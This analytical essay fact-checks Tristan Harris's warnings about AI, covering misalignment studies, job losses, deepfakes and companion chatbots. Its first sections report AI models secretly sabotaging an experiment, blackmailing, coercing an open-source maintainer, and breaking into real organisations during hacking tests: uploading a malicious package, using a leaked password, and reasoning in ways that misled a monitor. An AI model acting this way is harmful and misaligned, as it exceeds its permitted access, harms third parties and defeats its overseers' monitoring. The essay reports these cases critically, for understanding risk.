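The main reply to the critics is that developers need to find bad tendencies before they give AI more power. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes its simulated failures as "early warning signs". In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional version of its own company and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. Another model did something similar once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. The researchers caution that they deliberately looked for failures and tuned the scenario to particular models, so the rates are not a fair way to rank the models.

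They also cite a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintained a popular piece of open-source software rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The case shows that coercion by an AI is not limited to tests set in fictional companies, but one incident is not enough to establish how common it is.

### "The nature of AI itself"

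Harris's remark to Maher about "the nature of AI itself" resembled an earlier statement by Anthropic's researchers that the consistency across developers pointed to a more fundamental risk. According to InsideHook, Maher replied that AI trying to preserve itself had "been in every movie since I was a teenager".

Maher may have been close to the explanation. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI using tools such as email. A model treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters before its safety training, most likely from science fiction. In a related scenario, the AI behaved worse when the researchers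 gave it a name other than Claude.

They then tried to fix the problem. Showing Claude Sonnet 4 thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its values. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut it to about zero with much less data, even though the examples looked nothing like the test.

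A change in training largely removed the blackmail, which is good evidence against the claim that it comes from the nature of AI, but weaker evidence that the models are safe. Kutasov and colleagues report that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on such scenarios can therefore leave the problem in place while making it harder for the developer to detect.

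### Models in real systems

In December 2025 Harris told Bremmer that AI was "more like an intelligent species" than a tool. Bremmer's objection, which looked dated within a year, was that AI did not act autonomously and that it responded to incentives that people with profit motives had built into it. Harris took up the word "incentives" but did not address autonomy.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. OpenAI had announced its own models' breakout nine days earlier. Anthropic then found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, and published a fuller assessment of all four in September. The models had worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run. They had been told that they had no internet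 access, but a configuration error in the tests gave them access.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to retrieve secret information from a simulated target. It found a disposable email provider, registered an account on the site most Python software is installed from, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

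Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It later admitted relying too much on Claude's stated beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues had warned that reading a model's written reasoning literally could make the model look more sinister than it was, but here the same mistake made it look more innocent. One of Anthropic's automated monitors also treated the environment as simulated because of that reasoning, and would have missed the incident.

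These events support Harris's general warning better than the blackmail study does, because real organisations suffered the consequences. But they do not match the story he told. The models were trying too hard to finish a task people had given them, and Anthropic found no sign that they were trying to preserve themselves, hide their actions or pursue a goal of their own. One model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, although reruns suggested this was partly luck. Another tried to abandon its task, had no way to do so, and then broke into other systems.

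Anthropic cannot blame everything on the faulty configuration, either. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products, so ordinary users would be less likely to see such behaviour.

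### How far "uncontrollable" holds

Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that the previous rating was "very low". Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's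 internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

That reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that automates research. But it also found that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a finding directly relevant to Harris's fear of recursive self-improvement.

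Developers clearly cannot direct today's models reliably, though they have had more success in correcting and stopping them. On GZERO World, Harris gave a real example rather than one set in a fictional company: Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Adolf Hitler against Elon Musk's wishes. But xAI blamed a faulty update and reversed it within a day. Anthropic has also made some progress with correction. In a simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. People have been able to stop a model whenever they knew something was wrong, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident.

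These systems are therefore not reliably controlled, but "uncontrollable" is too strong a word. Such progress may encourage governments to keep racing, even though a 30% rate of severely harmful action would be intolerable in any system with access to a power grid or a weapon.

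## What does he say AI will do to jobs and daily life?

Harris warns that millions of people could lose their livelihoods to AI, which could happen even if it did exactly what their employers asked. Jobs were a minor theme for him in 2023. Neither he nor Raskin mentioned work in the NBC film, and *The AI Dilemma* dealt mainly with scams, fakes, hacking and the loss of trust. By October 2025 he was discussing entry-level jobs on *The Daily Show*, and jobs took up much of his conversations with Bartlett in November and Scott Galloway, a business professor, in December. Fortune (2026) listed the job market among his main concerns in February. His emphasis still varied with the host. When Bremmer mentioned displaced workers on GZERO World, Harris turned to teenagers' mental health.

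### "A tractor for everything"

Harris argues that general AI would automate mental work of every kind, whereas earlier machines each automated one kind of work. He is answering people who take comfort from the history of farming, which once employed nearly everyone and now employs only about 2% of people, the rest having found other work. A farmhand who lost his job to a tractor could move to a factory or an office, because the tractor could not do those jobs. In the transcript of the Galloway interview on StationLM's *The AI Dilemma with Tristan Harris* (2025), Harris calls general AI "a tractor for everything", including law, biology and programming. A bookkeeper who retrained as a paralegal would find that AI could already do that job too.

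He told Bartlett that employers would prefer AI because it doesn't sleep, fall ill, need health insurance or report wrongdoing, and that competition would force reluctant companies to follow. He made an exception for work in which people value the human relationship itself. He also spoke of a billion people unable to put food on the table, without saying where the number came from. In interviews within a month of each other, he told Bartlett that Elon Musk valued the market for Tesla's humanoid robot at $1 trillion and told Galloway it was $20 trillion.

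The argument holds only if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every task, including tasks not yet invented. Even then, some work might remain for people as long as computing power is scarce, because companies will use it where it earns the most and may hire people for the rest. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on, which is what Harris really fears.

Galloway objected that new technology usually destroys jobs for a while and then creates others. He gave the example of carmakers, whose profits from automating their factories helped pay for products nobody had foreseen, such as car stereos and heated seats. Harris answered that AI would do the opposite, helping workers at first and then replacing them once it had learned from their work. He credited this idea to the economist Anton Korinek and also cited Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University. As an example, he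 said social media companies encouraged people to make videos and then used those videos to train AI that makes its own. This plausibly explains how AI acquires a skill, but it isn't evidence that the same will happen to accountants.

Galloway also estimated that AI companies' share prices made sense only if their customers saved about $1 trillion a year, mostly by cutting staff. That would mean losing roughly 10 million jobs a year, or one in eight of the jobs he considered vulnerable. He thought it more likely that the shares would fall by 50% to 80%. Harris did not say which outcome he expected.

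### NAFTA and the "digital immigrants"

Harris calls AI "NAFTA 2.0", after the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico that took effect in 1994. In his account, politicians promised abundance and Americans did get cheap goods, but factories moved abroad and the middle class lost well-paid work. He predicts that AI, which he describes using Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a data center", will do the world's mental work for less than the minimum wage. He expects this to make products cheap again but leave many people without wages to buy them.

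Harris has the wrong agreement, because NAFTA did not cover China or South-East Asia, where he says the factories went. Chinese exports to America surged after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The history still helps his case. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and other economists estimated that Chinese competition cost the United States between 2 million and 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011. That was a small share of the workforce, but many factory towns had not recovered years later, because the people who lost their jobs did not move or retrain as easily as economists had expected.

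The comparison between AI and trade with China is weaker when it comes to who gets the money. Chinese workers spent some of their wages on foreign goods, but AI earns no wages, so the gains go to its owners and their customers. This could leave workers worse off than trade with China did. However, Congress can tax American AI companies, which it could not do with Chinese factories.

Harris also compares AI to "a flood of millions of new digital immigrants" with the ability of Nobel Prize winners, a comparison he credits to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He says that anyone who fears immigrants will take their job should fear AI far more. He told Galloway that people who see a new data centre in Virginia should picture 10 million digital immigrants who have just taken 10 million jobs, but he offered no calculation for that number. The comparison also leaves out the jobs that immigrants create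 when they spend their wages on housing, food and services. AI has no wages to spend, so in this respect the comparison understates his case.

### Taxing the gains

Bartlett proposed that if AI produces enormous wealth, governments could tax it and share it out, perhaps as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. "We just have to tax them," he said, a line that The Singju Post wrongly attributes to Harris. Harris doubted that the sums would add up. He asked when a small group that held all the wealth had ever consciously redistributed it, and how voters could pass such a tax when trillion-dollar companies would lobby against it.

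His historical question overlooks taxation, which doesn't depend on generosity. Governments built pensions and health services by compelling people to pay. His argument about power is better. In the Industrial Revolution, workers could form unions and strike because the factories needed them. If most of a country's income came from AI companies, the government would no longer need most people's labour, and those people would lose that leverage. Harris calls them the "useless class", a term he borrows from Harari, and describes the present as "the last moment that human political power will matter".

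Pensioners are a counterexample, since governments court them for their votes even though they have no labour to withdraw. But a state where hardly anyone worked would look more like one that lives on oil, and several oil-rich governments pay their citizens generously while giving them little say. Norway avoided this partly because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. Harris is right that the timing matters, though he is much too confident in saying "last moment".

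Sharing the gains between countries would be even harder. Harris asked whether OpenAI would pay for everyone in the Philippines if AI took over customer service there, and whether Americans would make that a priority. An American tax would not solve that problem, and Harris did not offer a solution. When Galloway asked what governments should do about chaos in the labour market, Harris listed "data dividends and data taxes" among other measures but did not explain how they would work.

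### What the 13% means

Bartlett asked whether there would be immense job losses whatever happened. "Absolutely," Harris said, and cited Brynjolfsson's research as showing "a 13% job loss in AI exposed jobs for young entry level college workers".

Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025. They used records from ADP, America's largest payroll software provider, to track employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, they found a 13% relative decline in employment since generative AI came into wide use, after allowing for changes that affected each company as a whole. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

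A 13% relative decline can mean a much smaller fall in employment. If employment starts at 100 in both groups and grows to 110 in comparable jobs, an exposed group that falls 13% behind ends at about 96 (110 × 0.87 = 95.7). Employment in that group has fallen by about 4%, and the rest of the gap is growth it missed. Harris's wording suggests that 13 of every 100 young workers lost their jobs. The researchers also grouped people by age and occupation, not by whether they had been to college.

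Harris's figure was also slightly out of date, which weakened his case. Two weeks before the interview appeared, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) had released a revision that put the decline at 16%. He told Bartlett that the trend was continuing, and it has. In August 2026 the researchers switched to a simpler comparison that does not adjust for each company. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they report that the gap on this measure grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones.

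The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. This fits the example Harris gave Bartlett of law firms that see no need for junior lawyers. He pointed out that such firms would eventually run short of senior lawyers, since juniors learn the profession by doing the simpler work. The declines also occur mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work.

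It is less certain that AI caused the gap. High interest rates also discourage hiring, but *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) argues that they do not explain why young people in exposed jobs suffered most. The gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when technology companies are excluded. However, the full August revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledges that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller effect. They call their findings descriptive and make no forecast. Their first finding, which Harris leaves out when he says "absolutely," is that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

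Other researchers have found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to earnings or hours by the end of 2024. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports similar conclusions from two June 2026 reviews. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between the use of AI and changes in American employment, and the International Labour Organization found that large-scale displacement was still limited. These results are compatible with the Stanford study, because young workers in occupations exposed to AI are too small a group to change the national totals much.

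All these figures cover the AI of the past few years, while Harris's larger forecast is about AGI, so they cannot refute it and do not yet confirm it.

### The Philippine test

Harris told Bartlett that "a huge percent of the jobs" in the Philippines were in customer service. The contact-centre industry employed 1.68 million people there in 2025, only about 3% of all workers, though it brings in a much larger share of the country's foreign earnings. The industry is still growing, according to industry association figures cited in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). It added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and is forecast to employ 1.73 million in 2026. The association has an interest in sounding confident, but its forecast implies slower growth. The Straits Times reports that the wider outsourcing industry has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at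 best, partly because the old target was unrealistic.

The worldwide trend supports Harris. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after growing without interruption since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

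The Philippines may be gaining jobs partly because other countries are losing them. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI helps with language. If she is right, AI could lead companies to move work to Manila for some years before it can do that work itself. American proposals to discourage offshoring threaten the same jobs, so AI would not necessarily be the cause of a future decline.

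Revelio Labs also tracked people who left call centres in middle-income countries, which bears on Harris's claim about retraining. Of those who moved to other work, only 10.8% entered better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Contrary to the extreme version of his argument, these workers did find other jobs, but mostly doing work that AI may also learn to do.

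### Fakes

On NBC in March 2023, Raskin predicted that "by the time of the election" people would not be able to tell real from fake. He was close to right about what people can tell by looking and listening. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 studies and found that people identified deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, about 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

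The 2024 elections did not go the way his warning implied. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, 2024) found that about half of the cases involved no attempt to deceive, and that the people who did intend to deceive could have made similar fakes cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the American result, although it worried about the effect on trust. Voters consider who posted a video and whether it fits what they already believe, as well as how real it looks.

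In 2025 Harris told Bartlett that two days earlier a friend's mother had phoned him in distress because her daughter had apparently called to say that someone was holding her hostage. The call was a scam that used an AI imitation of the daughter's voice. This example is more convincing than the one about voters because a frightened parent on the phone has far less chance to check.

### From attention to attachment

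Harris says the race for attention in social media has become a "race for attachment" in AI companions. A chatbot with more information about its user can give more personal answers, so the user is less likely to switch to a rival. The company therefore gains when people confide in the chatbot, and may also gain when they confide less in anyone else. Harris told Galloway that the founders of Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, had joked that they wanted to replace "your mom", not Google.

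Harris overstated how common it is to use ChatGPT for therapy. He told Bartlett that therapy had become its leading use, citing a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked uses by studying posts in online forums. OpenAI and academic economists analysed actual ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. That is still a very large number of intimate conversations, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

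His main example was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. Adam first used ChatGPT for homework. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drawn him away from his family. Harris said that when Adam wanted to leave a sign for someone at home to find, ChatGPT told him to make their conversation "the one place" where he shared it. The wording in the complaint is "the first place where someone actually sees you", which is less absolute than Harris's version but still discouraged Adam from letting his family know.

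Harris is not a neutral witness, because the Center for Humane Technology advised as an expert on the Raine case and, he told Galloway, on more than a dozen others. He also described seven new lawsuits against OpenAI as cases about children, but six of the seven users were adults. Four of the seven had died, and the other three said that ChatGPT had driven them into delusions.

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025, shortly before Harris's interview appeared. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, saying that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. No court had ruled on the claims when Harris spoke. OpenAI had introduced parental controls that September, but Harris told Bremmer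 that a journalist had got around them in under five minutes.

Galloway pressed Harris about the earlier case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. He asked whether the chatbot had led the boy towards suicide or had merely failed to raise the alarm. Harris preferred to talk about the pattern across many cases. A pattern in lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots cause suicides, because lawyers select cases in which something went terribly wrong. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning. Among so many people, there would be suicides even if chatbots had no effect, and chatbots may have led some users to get help.

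There is a case for protecting children even before that question is answered. Harris agreed with Galloway that no one under 18 should have a "synthetic relationship", though he was open to AI companions for lonely older people, who do not face the same risks to their development. He argued that only a law could keep minors out of these relationships, because any company that held back alone would lose users to its competitors. Yet Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, while facing lawsuits from several families. This is good evidence for another of his proposals, which is to make companies liable for the harm their products cause.
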